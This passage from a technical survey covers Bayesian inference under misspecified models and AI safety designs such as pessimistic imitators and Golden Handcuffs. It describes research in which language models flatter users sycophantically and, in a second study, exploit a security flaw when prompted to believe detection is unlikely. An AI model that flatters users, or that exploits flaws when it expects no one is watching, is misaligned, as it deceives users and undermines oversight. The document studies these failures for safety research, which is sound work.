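A reward-maximising agent could always cover the sensor with a KL divergence of only 3.5 nats from the Bayesian imitator. Its divergence from the pessimistic imitator would be infinite, because one plausible model assigns zero probability to the cleaner covering the sensor. Cohen and colleagues summarise the switch to a pessimistic imitator as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

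Hypotheses are ranked by posterior probability, and each counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all hypotheses ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true demonstrator, that demonstrator stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. For 99% confidence when the true demonstrator has a prior of one in a million, α must be below one in 100 million.

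The safety guarantee follows in one step. As long as the true demonstrator is in the plausible set, the minimum cannot exceed the probability that the demonstrator really gives to an action. Every policy is therefore at least as far from the pessimistic imitator as from the demonstrator:

KL(π‖imitator) ≥ KL(π‖τ)

An agent that stays within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the trusted person, which ordinary training did not guarantee.

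Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the imitator asks for help less and less often. The sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking, over all time, has a finite expected value. In their toy example, an imitator learns to choose restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency, with about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help 487 times per run on average, and no client left. Only about 12,300 steps in each run involved a client's request, so it asked on roughly 4% of those. If all the models start out equally likely, the theoretical limit for this example is about 2 × 10^50, so the theorem is little use for estimating how much help a real system would need.

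No one has a practical version for large models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate the plausible set, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, since the collection might miss an important possibility. They also accept that the agent will sometimes have to stop and ask, and that staying close to human behaviour limits how far it can surpass people.

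Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) describe a more practical method in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, though it selects answers and does not train an agent. The method draws an answer from one of several models at random and checks the probability each model assigns to it. An answer that is likely under only a few models will probably fail the check. After a set number of failures, R, the method returns no answer. The designer specifies how many models are safe, without having to know which. If that number is *s*, the risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the *s* safest models. For example, if three out of five models are safe, each with a one-in-a-million risk, and R is 10, the overall risk is at most one in 100,000. However, even harmless language models may overlap very little in what they write, and the method would then return no answer most of the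 time.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the openness of Solomonoff induction as a safeguard. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. Past data cannot rule out that all rewards will drop to −L at the first snowfall, just as they cannot rule out that people will start maximising reward then. The agent's expected value therefore falls sharply when something simple and unprecedented happens, and a human or other trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for a large enough L, the reward-maximising part of the agent is never the first to cause a given simple event.

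The required L doubles with every additional bit needed to describe the event. The agent also avoids new things that would be good, and it might build a successor that lacks the safeguard. Like the pessimistic imitator with an unrestricted set of programs, this agent cannot be run exactly on any computer.

Both designs also assume realizability, meaning that the true demonstrator or the true environment is among the hypotheses. Some assumption of this kind seems hard to avoid. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) assumes instead that the agent can recognise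 when a new situation resembles one it already knows.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that realizability is unrealistic in many settings, because a computer model of a person will always differ from the person. They hope that the imitator will still be safe if the closest available model rarely does anything bad, but they have not proved it. The pessimistic imitator asks for help when its hypotheses disagree, but they can agree and still be wrong. If both models of the cleaner gave a probability of 0.10 to covering the sensor on carpet, the robot would cover it 10% of the time there and would never ask whether the cleaner does the same.

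## What Bayesian updating does when every hypothesis is wrong

Bayesian updating only moves probability among the hypotheses an agent starts with. If all of them are false, the agent can still become almost certain of one, and more data usually makes it more certain. This affects any controller that learns its model of the world. It also affects safeguards such as the pessimistic imitator, whose guarantee assumes that one of the hypotheses is true.

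### Why the closest fit wins

Take two hypotheses, p₁ and p₂, which give different probabilities to each observation. After n independent observations, Bayes' rule gives

log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ log( p₁(xᵢ) / p₂(xᵢ) )

Let P be the process that really generates the data. By the law of large numbers, the sum divided by n approaches the average of a single term under P. Adding and subtracting log P(x) turns this average into a difference between two divergences:

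E[ log( p₁(x) / p₂(x) ) ] = KL(P‖p₂) − KL(P‖p₁)

If p₁ is closer to the truth by δ nats, its odds therefore grow roughly as exp(nδ), and the prior odds soon stop mattering. This holds even when neither divergence is zero. The same applies to every pair of hypotheses, so the posterior concentrates on the closest-fitting one. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, traces this result to Berk's 1966 work. Kleijn and van der Vaart extended it to models with infinitely many parameters in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*. Jewson adds that in models with finitely many parameters, more data weakens the influence of a wrong prior but generally does not correct a wrong likelihood.

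The hypothesis closest to the truth in KL(P‖p) may not be the one that best suits the agent's task. The divergence is averaged over the true distribution P, so it penalizes a hypothesis heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that happens, but only slightly for giving some probability to things that never happen. Suppose the cleaning robot's brush works in 80% of attempts, and its sensor independently glitches in 1%. Model A is right about the brush but puts the probability of a glitch at one in a million. Model B is right about glitches but puts the brush's success rate at 65%. A's divergence from the truth is 0.082 nats per attempt and B's is 0.054, so after 10,000 attempts B's log-likelihood is higher by 280 nats on average. If the robot also has a mop that works 70% of the time, it will now choose the mop, although the brush is better.

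### A coin that neither hypothesis describes

Suppose an agent must estimate a coin's chance of heads, with the squared error as its penalty. The true chance is 0.5, but the agent considers only 0.4 and 0.6 and gives them equal weight. The best estimate is the posterior average, so before seeing any tosses the agent answers 0.5, which is correct.

Each head then multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.6 hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so every toss moves the log odds up or down by 0.405 nats. The two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, so the log odds have no drift. But they follow a random walk, and their typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of tosses.

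| Tosses | Median odds for the favoured value | Number the agent names | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 11 to 1 | 0.416 or 0.584 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 7,500 to 1 | 0.400 or 0.600 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 9 × 10^11 to 1 | 0.400 or 0.600 | 0.010 |

After 10,000 tosses, the agent is nearly certain of a false value determined by chance, and its decisions are worse than they were before the first toss. The number the agent names doesn't affect how the coin lands, so its choices have not distorted the evidence.

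The median case has 5,034 heads. A person would suspect a fair coin from that total. The sequence is exp(190) times as probable under a fair coin as under a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads, and exp(218) times as probable as under a coin with a 0.4 chance. But the posterior depends only on the difference between the exponents, which is about 28 nats in favour of 0.6. An engineer could run a separate check and find that both hypotheses fit very badly, but updating does not include that check.

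Now suppose we replace the coin with a trusted person who chooses each of two actions half the time, and a pessimistic imitator has the same two hypotheses. At first, the imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, 0.4, and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. After 10,000 observations, the less favoured hypothesis has a probability of about 10^−12. If the imitator's plausibility threshold is one in 100 million, it drops that hypothesis, chooses one action 60% of the time and never asks for help again.

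This outcome can occur even when one hypothesis fits better than the other. If the coin's true chance is 0.51, then 0.6 is a closer fit than 0.4, and over 10,000 tosses the log odds drift towards 0.6 by about 81 nats. The agent settles on 0.6, as the concentration theorem predicts, and its squared error rises from 0.0001 to 0.0081. If it had considered every value between 0.4 and 0.6, it would have settled close to 0.51 and made almost no error.

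### What the width of a posterior measures

When a model has a continuous parameter, the posterior usually approaches a bell curve around the closest-fitting value. Its width depends on how sharply the likelihood falls on either side of that value, which reflects how much the predictions of neighbouring hypotheses differ. The width does not depend on how far the hypotheses are from the truth.

If the model is correct, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that the posterior's width matches the sampling error, which is how much the estimate would vary if someone collected the data again. A 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior probability, then contains the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. If the model is misspecified, the posterior still approaches a bell curve, but its width no longer matches the sampling error.

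For example, suppose someone weighs an object 100 times on a scale whose readings have a standard deviation of 3 grams, but the model assumes 1 gram. The posterior's standard deviation is 0.1 grams, while the estimate's actual standard deviation is 0.3 grams. A 95% credible interval would contain the true weight only 49% of the time. Taking more readings would not help, because both standard deviations shrink at the same rate. If the readings were more precise than the model assumed, the interval would be too wide instead. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that the true coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

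A newer approach, predictive Bayesian inference, replaces the prior and likelihood with a rule for predicting the next observation, but it has the same weakness. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (2026) reports simulations in which a rule that understated the variance produced overconfident posteriors, and one that overstated it produced underconfident ones.

### Near-certainty about evolutionary trees

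Biologists use Bayesian inference to work out which species are most closely related. The hypotheses are possible evolutionary trees, and the data are DNA sequences. To calculate a likelihood, biologists also need a model of how DNA changes over time. Every such model is a simplification, so the likelihood is wrong even for the correct tree.

The first analysis of this kind assigned a posterior probability of 0.9999 to a sensible tree for five species of great apes, using only 739 positions in the DNA. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, call that figure "uncomfortably high". Probabilities of 100% have since become so common that biologists usually report only those below 100%. Some of the 100% values must be spurious, because analyses of the same data under different models of DNA change can support conflicting trees.

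Yang and Zhu explain this with the same coin example, which they call the fair-coin paradox. They calculate that the posterior probability of either value stays between 1% and 99% in 27% of datasets with 1,000 tosses, 8.8% with 10,000 and 0.9% with a million. They also prove that whenever two hypotheses are equally wrong and make different predictions, the posterior probability of each goes to 0 or 1 at random as the data grow. Giving the hypotheses adjustable parameters does not prevent this.

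Real hypotheses are rarely wrong by exactly the same amount, so Yang and Zhu also compared 0.42 with 0.6 as the probability of heads for a fair coin. With enough tosses, nearly all the probability goes to 0.42, the closer value. But with 1,000 tosses, 0.6 gets a probability above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. This happens in more than 1% of datasets at every size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. In their words, the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". This overconfidence in the worse value disappears when both values are wrong in the same direction, as with 0.4 and 0.42, because the data then clearly favor the better one.

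They found the same pattern in simulated DNA from four species. The positions in the DNA evolved at different rates, but the analysis assumed a single rate. The true tree was the closest fit, but it differed from the two alternatives by only one very short branch. They simulated 1,000 datasets of each size.

| Positions in the DNA | True tree gets less than 1% | A wrong tree gets more than 99% |
|---|---|---|
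| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

Ten times as much data made the errors three to four times as common before they started to decline. An engineer who tested such a system on small datasets could conclude that it was fairly safe and then see it get worse.

Yang and Zhu think it may be legitimate to say that Bayes' rule is working correctly and the user is at fault for leaving out the truth, but they still consider extreme sensitivity to the assumed model a bad property in a method of inference. They also consider adding the missing hypothesis. In the coin example, this means giving some prior probability to the value 0.5. For species, it means including trees in which several branches split at once. Such trees may not be biologically plausible, and the results then depend heavily on how much prior probability they receive.

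### When the posterior misses the closest fit

The concentration theorem has conditions, and its conclusion can fail in a problem that looks routine. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) used standard Bayesian regression to fit curves to data whose true relationship was a flat line at zero. About half of the points had inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 and outputs with random noise. The rest lay exactly at (0, 0). The hypotheses were polynomials of degree 0 to 50, and they were wrong only in having the same amount of noise everywhere. The flat line was among them and was the closest fit.

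With 100 points, the posterior favoured needlessly complicated curves that predicted badly, even though the points at (0, 0) lie exactly on the correct line and should make the problem easier. The main experiments replaced the polynomials with 50 possible inputs, only four of which affected the output. In an earlier technical report with the same title, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), the squared error was about three times the best achievable level for samples of up to 100 points. The method eventually recovered, but it needed far more data with 100 possible inputs. When the noise really was the same everywhere, the extra inputs did no harm.

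This can happen because an average of several hypotheses may predict better than any one of them. For example, an even mixture of two coins with chances 0.4 and 0.6 of heads predicts a single toss as a fair coin would. In the regression, the mixture of complicated curves predicted a much narrower range of outputs near x = 0 than elsewhere. This suited the noiseless points, but no single curve could do the same because each assumed equal noise everywhere. The mixture therefore gave the data high probability, and its members kept their high posterior weight though each was a poor guide to the relationship. Grünwald and van Ommen call this effect hypercompression. It can occur only if the set of hypotheses leaves out some of their mixtures.

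Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, also give examples in which the usual condition, that the prior gives some probability to hypotheses close to the best one, is not enough for the posterior to concentrate.

The regression result is limited because Grünwald and van Ommen chose the data to cause problems for standard Bayes, and they did not prove that the error would persist forever with infinitely many possible inputs. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved permanent failure, but in a more artificial classification problem. The regression error was smaller but still present when the easy points had a little noise. The 2017 paper cites later work in which its proposed repair did substantially better than standard Bayes on several real datasets.

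### Repairs and what they leave to choose

Statisticians have developed several ways to make posteriors less confident when the model may be wrong. The table shows the number the agent would give under three of them after seeing 5,034 heads in 10,000 tosses.

| Method | Number named | What someone must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard posterior | 0.600 | – |
| Tempered, learning rate 0.1 | 0.588 | The learning rate |
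| Tempered, learning rate 0.01 | 0.514 | The learning rate |
| Bagged, 10,000 tosses per resample | 0.550 | The size of the resamples |
| Bagged, 100 tosses per resample | 0.505 | The size of the resamples |
| Predictively oriented | 0.503 | The scoring rule, learning rate and prior |

A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power w, called the learning rate:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^w

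A w below 1 gives the data less weight. Jewson explains that the standard posterior is the distribution q over hypotheses that minimises the average negative log-likelihood under q plus KL(q‖prior). This is the objective of KL-regularised reinforcement learning with the log-likelihood as the reward, and lowering w has the same effect as raising the temperature.

Tempering slows the agent's updating but does not give it a better hypothesis. At a learning rate of 0.1, the log odds in the coin example are a tenth as large, so the agent becomes just as overconfident after 100 times as many tosses. For a continuous parameter, tempering can correct the width of the posterior. In the scale example, a learning rate of 1/9 would make the posterior three times as wide, which is the correct width. But if the model had a second parameter whose interval was already the right width, the same learning rate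 would make that interval three times too wide. Jewson notes that no single rate can generally correct every parameter.

Jewson lists methods for setting the rate that match the information gained from an experiment, match the variation between resampled datasets, or aim for intervals with the correct coverage. Grünwald and van Ommen developed another, SafeBayes. For each candidate rate, it goes through the data in order, draws a hypothesis at random from the current tempered posterior and measures how well that hypothesis alone predicts the next point. It then selects the rate with the lowest average loss. Scoring the whole mixture's prediction, as ordinary Bayesian methods do, would reward hypercompression and leave the rate close to 1.

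In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. SafeBayes would not help with the fair coin, because the hypotheses 0.4 and 0.6 predict each new toss equally well on average, so every learning rate has the same expected loss. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in their supplementary material that SafeBayes, and tempering in general, cannot solve some problems.

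Huggins and Miller (2023) propose bagging for choices between discrete models. They draw many new datasets at random from the original data, calculate the posterior for each and average the results. If a small change in the data would make the posterior favour a different model, the average stays moderate. Bagging removes much of the false confidence in the coin example. It would not help if the true chance were 0.51 and the agent had a million tosses, because almost every new dataset would favour 0.6.

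A more radical change is to replace the likelihood with a loss that measures the errors someone cares about. If the robot's designers judged its two models only by how well they predicted a clean floor, the model with the correct figure for the brush would be ahead by about 540 nats after 10,000 attempts. But the designers would have to decide which errors matter, and that depends on what they want the robot to do. Correcting an error about the world can therefore require information about the goal. The designers would also have to set the scale of the loss, because multiplying it by a constant changes how concentrated the posterior is, though not which hypothesis it favours.

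Other methods correct the intervals directly. The standard correction estimates the sampling error from the scatter of the data and uses it in place of the posterior's width. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) calls a 95% interval well calibrated if, with enough data, it contains the closest-fitting value 95% of the time. Such an interval is useful when someone wants to know the closest-fitting value, as in the example with the scale. It is less useful if someone fits a straight line to data that follow y = x² for x between 0 and 1, then uses the line to predict y at x = 2. The closest line, y = x − 1/6, gives 1.83, but the true value is 4. As the data accumulate, even a perfectly calibrated interval will shrink around 1.83.

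McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, argue that growing certainty is the wrong response to data that a model cannot explain. They point out that physicists do not become more confident in a theory as they collect measurements that contradict it. Their method weights the hypotheses so that their mixture predicts well. If one hypothesis is true, the weights concentrate on it. Otherwise they can remain spread out however much data arrives. For a fair coin, the weights approach one half each, and for a coin with a chance of 0.51 they approach 0.45 and 0.55, which gives exactly the right prediction. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) takes a similar approach to imperfect physical models.

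McLatchie and colleagues interpret each weight as the share of the data that a hypothesis describes best. The weights are not probabilities that a hypothesis is true, so a controller that planned as if they were could go wrong. For example, if it treated equal weights as uncertainty about a single fixed coin, it would expect either about 40 or about 60 heads in the next 100 tosses, when the most likely number is 50. The method also has no simple rule for updating the current weights with one new observation, which is inconvenient for an agent that learns as it acts. The method can only mix the hypotheses it has, so if the coin's true chance of heads were 0.7, it would settle on 0.6.

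### True and closest-fitting values

Economists often report the closest-fitting value, also called the pseudo-true value, as an estimate of a real quantity, such as the average effect of a treatment. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) ask when a Bayesian should accept this. They assume the distribution of the data is known exactly, which removes sampling error, so any remaining uncertainty comes from the model being wrong.

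Suppose five thermometers measure the temperature of one room, and after unlimited readings their averages are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 degrees. If the model gives them equal weight and assumes that none has a systematic error, the posterior concentrates entirely on 12 degrees. It would do the same if the averages were 2, 7, 12, 17 and 22. A more careful Bayesian would also have a prior over the systematic errors, and the posterior for the temperature would depend on that prior.

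Andrews and colleagues study priors under which errors of the same total size are equally probable in every direction. They prove that the posterior concentrates on the closest-fitting value if the expected size of the errors shrinks towards zero and very large errors are extremely improbable. Such a prior amounts to assuming that misspecification is negligible. The posterior keeps concentrating even when the data show that the model is badly wrong, because under this prior the errors are almost certainly no larger than the data require. The smallest errors that could explain the thermometers' averages put the temperature at 12.

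This conclusion fails if the Bayesian gives even a one-in-a-billion chance to a second, broader prior that allows errors of any size. The observed disagreement is almost impossible under the first prior, so nearly all the probability moves to the second, and the posterior for the temperature stays spread out. The posterior also stays spread out if the original prior gives large errors a modest probability, as a t distribution does. It then becomes wider as the thermometers disagree more.

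Berk's result shows that the posterior concentrates on the closest fit among the available hypotheses, but not that the real quantity is there. An agent needs a further assumption about the size of the model's errors before it can treat that hypothesis as a fact about the world, and standard Bayesian updating assumes those errors are zero.

Andrews and colleagues also construct an interval that allows for misspecification of any size. In this example it is the ordinary t interval, applied to the disagreement between the thermometers instead of to sampling error. It gives 12 ± 2.0 degrees at the 95% level. With only two thermometers, whose readings average 10 and 14, it would be 12 ± 25, because a single difference is little evidence of how large the errors usually are. The more common approach assumes a maximum total error and accepts every temperature consistent with it. Oddly, the range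 of accepted temperatures then gets narrower as the thermometers disagree more, because the disagreement uses up more of the allowed error.

Someone must still choose how much weight each thermometer gets and assume that errors are equally probable in every direction. The 95% figure is also an average over the prior, so it does not guarantee coverage for any particular set of errors. If each of the five thermometers averaged exactly 12, the interval would have zero width, even if a shared fault made them all read three degrees too high.

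## When the agent's actions decide which evidence it sees

An agent's observations depend on its actions, so if it stops taking an action, it also stops collecting evidence about that action. With fixed data, updating under a wrong model usually settles on the hypothesis that fits the data best. But an agent's choices affect its data and so help determine which hypothesis fits best. A false belief can therefore lead to actions that produce evidence for that belief.

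### Where the loop comes to rest

Economists have worked out where such a loop can stop. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, combine Berk's theorem about wrong models with the game-theoretic idea of an equilibrium. For a single agent, let σ(a) be the share of the time it takes action a. Let P(·|a) be the true distribution of outcomes after that action, and p(·|a, θ) the distribution under hypothesis θ. The misfit of θ is

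K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(a) KL( P(·|a) ‖ p(·|a, θ) )

The action shares σ are a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

1. Every action the agent takes has the highest expected payoff under that belief.
2. The belief gives probability only to the hypotheses with the smallest misfit K(σ, θ).

A Nash equilibrium has the same first condition but requires the belief to be correct. The weights σ(a) create the feedback loop between actions and beliefs, because a hypothesis can be badly wrong about an action the agent rarely takes and still have a small misfit. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if an agent's behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

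*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a later survey (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026), includes the case of an overconfident worker. Output equals (ability + effort) × return, plus random noise. The worker is certain of a wrong value for their own ability and tries to learn the return. Suppose the worker's ability is 1 but they believe it is 2, the true return is 1, and their payoff is output minus half the square of effort. The worker's optimal effort then equals their estimate of the return.

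If the worker starts at the correct effort of 1, output averages 2. The worker expected (2 + 1) × return, so they infer a return of 0.67 and cut effort to 0.67. At lower effort, the overestimated ability accounts for a larger part of the expected output, so the inferred return falls further. Effort settles at 0.62, where the worker predicts an average output of 2.62 × 0.62 = 1.62. This matches the actual average because the error about the return cancels the error about ability.

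Economists already had a related concept, self-confirming equilibrium, in which people keep a false belief about an action because they never try it. Trying it would correct them if their model includes the truth, as it may well do. Esponda and Pouzo stress that when the model excludes the truth, as the worker's does, false beliefs can last even if people keep experimenting.

A wrong model can also be harmless. In another of their examples, people pay a progressive tax but believe tax rises with income in a straight line. If they think the line can have any intercept, the slope that fits best equals the average marginal rate around the income they choose, and they work the right amount. If they think the line must pass through zero, they mistake the average rate for the marginal rate and work too much.

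### When behaviour does not settle

In some problems, no single action is an equilibrium. Suppose a seller can charge 2 or 10. On average, the seller sells 34 units at a price of 2, earning 68, and 2 units at a price of 10, earning 20. The seller assumes that sales equal α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The correct values, α = 42 and β = 4, are outside these ranges.

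A seller who always charges 2 gets a best fit of α = 40 and β = 3. This predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so the seller raises the price. But a seller who always charges 10 finds that every best-fitting line predicts a revenue of at least 53 at a price of 2, and goes back to charging 2. The only equilibrium is to charge 10 one time in 36 and 2 otherwise. Esponda and Pouzo prove that, under their conditions, an equilibrium always exists if such mixtures are allowed, but an agent's behaviour may never reach it.

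*Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) gives a weaker prediction that does not require behaviour to converge. The procedure starts with all available actions. Each round keeps only those that are the best choice under some belief that fits the data from some mixture of the remaining actions, and the rounds continue until no more actions are removed. The surviving actions are called rationalizable, and every action the agent keeps returning to must be among them. If only one survives, behaviour converges to it, but both of the seller's prices survive.

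### An agent that cannot separate agreement from approval

*Epistemic Traps* uses these ideas to explain sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. In its model, an agent answers users who hold a false belief. It can agree or give an honest correction, and its reward is 1 if the user approves and 0 otherwise. The agent knows that it wants approval but must learn which answers earn it, and it can consider only hypotheses of the form

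p(approval | agreement) = θ

p(approval | honesty) = 1 − θ

It therefore cannot represent users who usually approve both answers, or neither.

To find the best-fitting θ, sort the possible events by their probability under the model. An approved agreement and a rejected honest answer both have probability θ, while a rejected agreement and an approved honest answer both have probability 1 − θ. The agent's whole history is therefore like a series of tosses of one coin. Let s be the share of answers that agree, and let A and H be the true approval rates for agreement and honesty. The share of events with probability θ is

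θ* = sA + (1 − s)(1 − H)

The average log-likelihood is θ* log θ + (1 − θ*) log(1 − θ), which is highest at θ = θ*. The agent prefers to agree whenever θ* is above 0.5.

Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of honesty 80% of the time. If the agent agrees a fraction s of the time, then θ* = 0.2 + 0.4s, which is above 0.5 whenever the agent agrees more than 75% of the time.

| Share of answers that agree | θ* | Approval the agent expects for honesty | Answer it prefers |
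|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Honesty |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Honesty |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.44 | Agreement |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Agreement |

An agent that always agrees predicts the approval rate for agreement perfectly, but gets 0.2 less reward per answer than it could. An agent that answers honestly one time in ten sees users approve 80% of its honest answers. It still predicts an approval rate of only 44% for them, because the many approved agreements count as evidence against honesty and outweigh the few honest answers.

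The long-run outcome depends on whether each approval rate is above or below one half:

| Users approve agreement | Users approve honesty | Stable under this model | Best choice with correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half the time | Less than half | Agreement only | Agreement |
| Less than half | More than half | Honesty only | Honesty |
| More than half | More than half | Either, depending on the start | Whichever users approve more |
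| Less than half | Less than half | Neither on its own | Whichever users approve more |

An agent with correct beliefs ends up honest whenever users approve of honesty more often than agreement. Under the flawed model, honesty is guaranteed only if users approve of honesty more than half of the time and of agreement less than half of the time. If all combinations of approval rates are equally likely, the share of cases in which honesty is certain falls from 50% to 25%.

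When users usually reject both answers, giving either one makes the other look better to the agent. The paper's claim that this case has no equilibrium holds only if the agent always gives the same answer. If users approve of agreement 20% of the time and honesty 40% of the time, agreeing a quarter of the time and being honest otherwise is an equilibrium, with θ* = 0.5.

The paper applies the same equations to hallucination by replacing agreement with fluent falsehoods and honesty with less fluent truths.

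### Why more exploration may not help

Comparing the flawed model with correct beliefs makes it look somewhat worse than it is, because an agent with correct beliefs already knows the approval rates. An agent with a separate estimate for each answer would have to learn them, and a few early rejections could make it stop giving honest answers permanently. But if it kept giving an honest answer one time in ten, it would eventually learn that users approve 80% of them. Under the flawed model, the agent would have to be honest more than a quarter of the time, for long enough to outweigh its past agreements.

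Active inference agents can fall into the same kind of loop. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* reports simulations in which agents that pursued only their goals typically began with a poor model, acted on it and collected more poor data, which entrenched the error. The paper calls this a "bad bootstrap". A bonus for information gain would normally encourage such an agent to try other actions, but it would not help in the sycophancy model. According to that model, honest answers and agreements are equally informative about θ, so both get the same bonus.

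Thompson sampling, which chooses actions using random draws from the posterior, has the same difficulty. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies its behaviour when there are two actions, each best under a different one of two hypotheses. If each action produces data that favour the hypothesis under which it is best, the agent eventually becomes certain of one hypothesis, and chance determines which. If both actions produce data that favour the same hypothesis, the agent becomes certain of that one. If each action produces data that favour the hypothesis under which the other action is best, the agent's beliefs fluctuate forever. These cases match the outcomes in the sycophancy model.

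For example, suppose an agent considers only θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.6, and the approval rates are again 60% for agreement and 80% for honesty. If it starts out thinking both values are equally likely and uses Thompson sampling, it has a 12% chance of becoming permanently sycophantic. If it starts out 88% sure that agreement gets more approval, the chance is 69%. The random draws make it explore, but less as it becomes more certain.

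An agent that plans ahead can still fall into this trap. Esponda and Pouzo show that an action is stable if it is the single best choice under every belief that best fits the data it produces. An agent whose beliefs start close enough to one of these will probably settle on that action, even if it values experiments for what they might teach it. Always agreeing meets this condition because the best fit is θ = 0.6, and agreeing is clearly better at that value. An agent that is nearly sure of θ expects to learn almost nothing from an honest answer.

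Updating cannot give the agent a better set of hypotheses, as Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) note in *Which misspecifications persist*. Someone else would have to add hypotheses that give the two answers separate approval rates.

### The experiments with language models

*Epistemic Traps* tested its predictions on six models: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. Simulated users stated false beliefs, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose between "AGREE" and "CORRECT". It was told to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to look at the history to see what earned it. Each score was drawn at random by computer, according to the approval rate for the chosen answer.

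The researchers used a 10 × 10 grid of approval rates. At each grid point, they ran 50 steps with each of ten random seeds and showed the model its ten most recent interactions. They measured how often it agreed over roughly the last ten steps, and how often it changed its answer from one step to the next.

The results broadly matched the predicted regions. The models almost never agreed with users who usually approved honesty and rejected agreement, and nearly always agreed with users who did the reverse. When users usually approved both, outcomes varied widely between runs, and some runs remained stuck on agreement. The models changed their answers most often when users usually rejected both.

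This is good evidence that the models' behaviour depends on more than which answer pays better. It is weaker evidence that they confuse agreement with approval, because simpler explanations predict similar patterns. For example, a model needs no beliefs about users to repeat any answer that earned approval and switch after a rejection. If users approve each answer 80% of the time, such a model switches on 20% of steps and can look stuck. If they approve each answer 20% of the time, it switches on 80% of steps.

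A model with separate estimates for the two answers could also behave this way if it had a short memory. After ten agreements in a row, its history contains no honest answers. If its default estimate is that users approve an untested answer half of the time, it will keep agreeing when users approve of agreement 60% of the time and try an honest answer when they approve of agreement 40% of the time. The boundary is then at one half, as the theory predicts, even though the model doesn't conflate agreement with approval.

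A more direct test would give the models a history that separates these explanations. For example, suppose users approved six out of eight agreements and both honest answers. The flawed model counts six events in favour of agreement and four against, so it agrees. A model that estimates the two approval rates separately gets 75% for agreement and 100% for honesty, so it would tend to choose honesty. The researchers could also have asked the models what approval rates they expected, but they measured only the choices.

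The ten-step history also approximates a posterior poorly. The paper cites earlier work that interprets learning from a prompt as implicit Bayesian inference, but a Bayesian agent would not discard observations older than the last ten. If users approve of agreement 60% of the time, the estimate of θ stays near 0.6 over a long history. Over only ten agreements, there is a 17% chance that users approve fewer than five, which would be enough to make the agent try honesty. The agent can therefore escape a trap in the experiment that would be permanent in the theory. The models' weights also did not change, so the experiment does not show that training on human feedback produces these equilibria.

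### Beliefs set by instruction

The second study examined perceived risk. The models could report a security flaw for a guaranteed reward of 10, or exploit it and gain 100 if they weren't caught but lose 100 if they were. Exploiting has the higher expected reward only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. The researchers used system prompts to restrict what the models believed about this chance. Models told that it was below 10% exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when they were always caught, while models told that it was above 90% almost never did, even when they were never caught. A third group, told to estimate the risk from experience but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%, exploited the flaw at an intermediate rate.

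The paper concludes that an agent's prior beliefs determine whether it is safe, but its prompts also assigned roles and priorities. One group was told that they were red-team hackers who rarely update their estimate, "even after failures". The pessimistic group was told, "Safety is your highest priority." That sentence sets a goal, so the group's caution might come from the goal, the belief or simply following instructions. A cleaner experiment would change the stated risk while keeping the role and priorities the same.

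The third group is the weakest test of the theory because both actions are rationalizable for it, so no rate of exploiting could have contradicted the prediction. A Bayesian agent with a full memory would have stopped exploiting when the true risk was high, because each attempt would have taught it more about the danger. The models may have kept trying the exploit partly because, after ten safe choices, their history no longer contained any failures.

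### Designing beliefs instead of rewards

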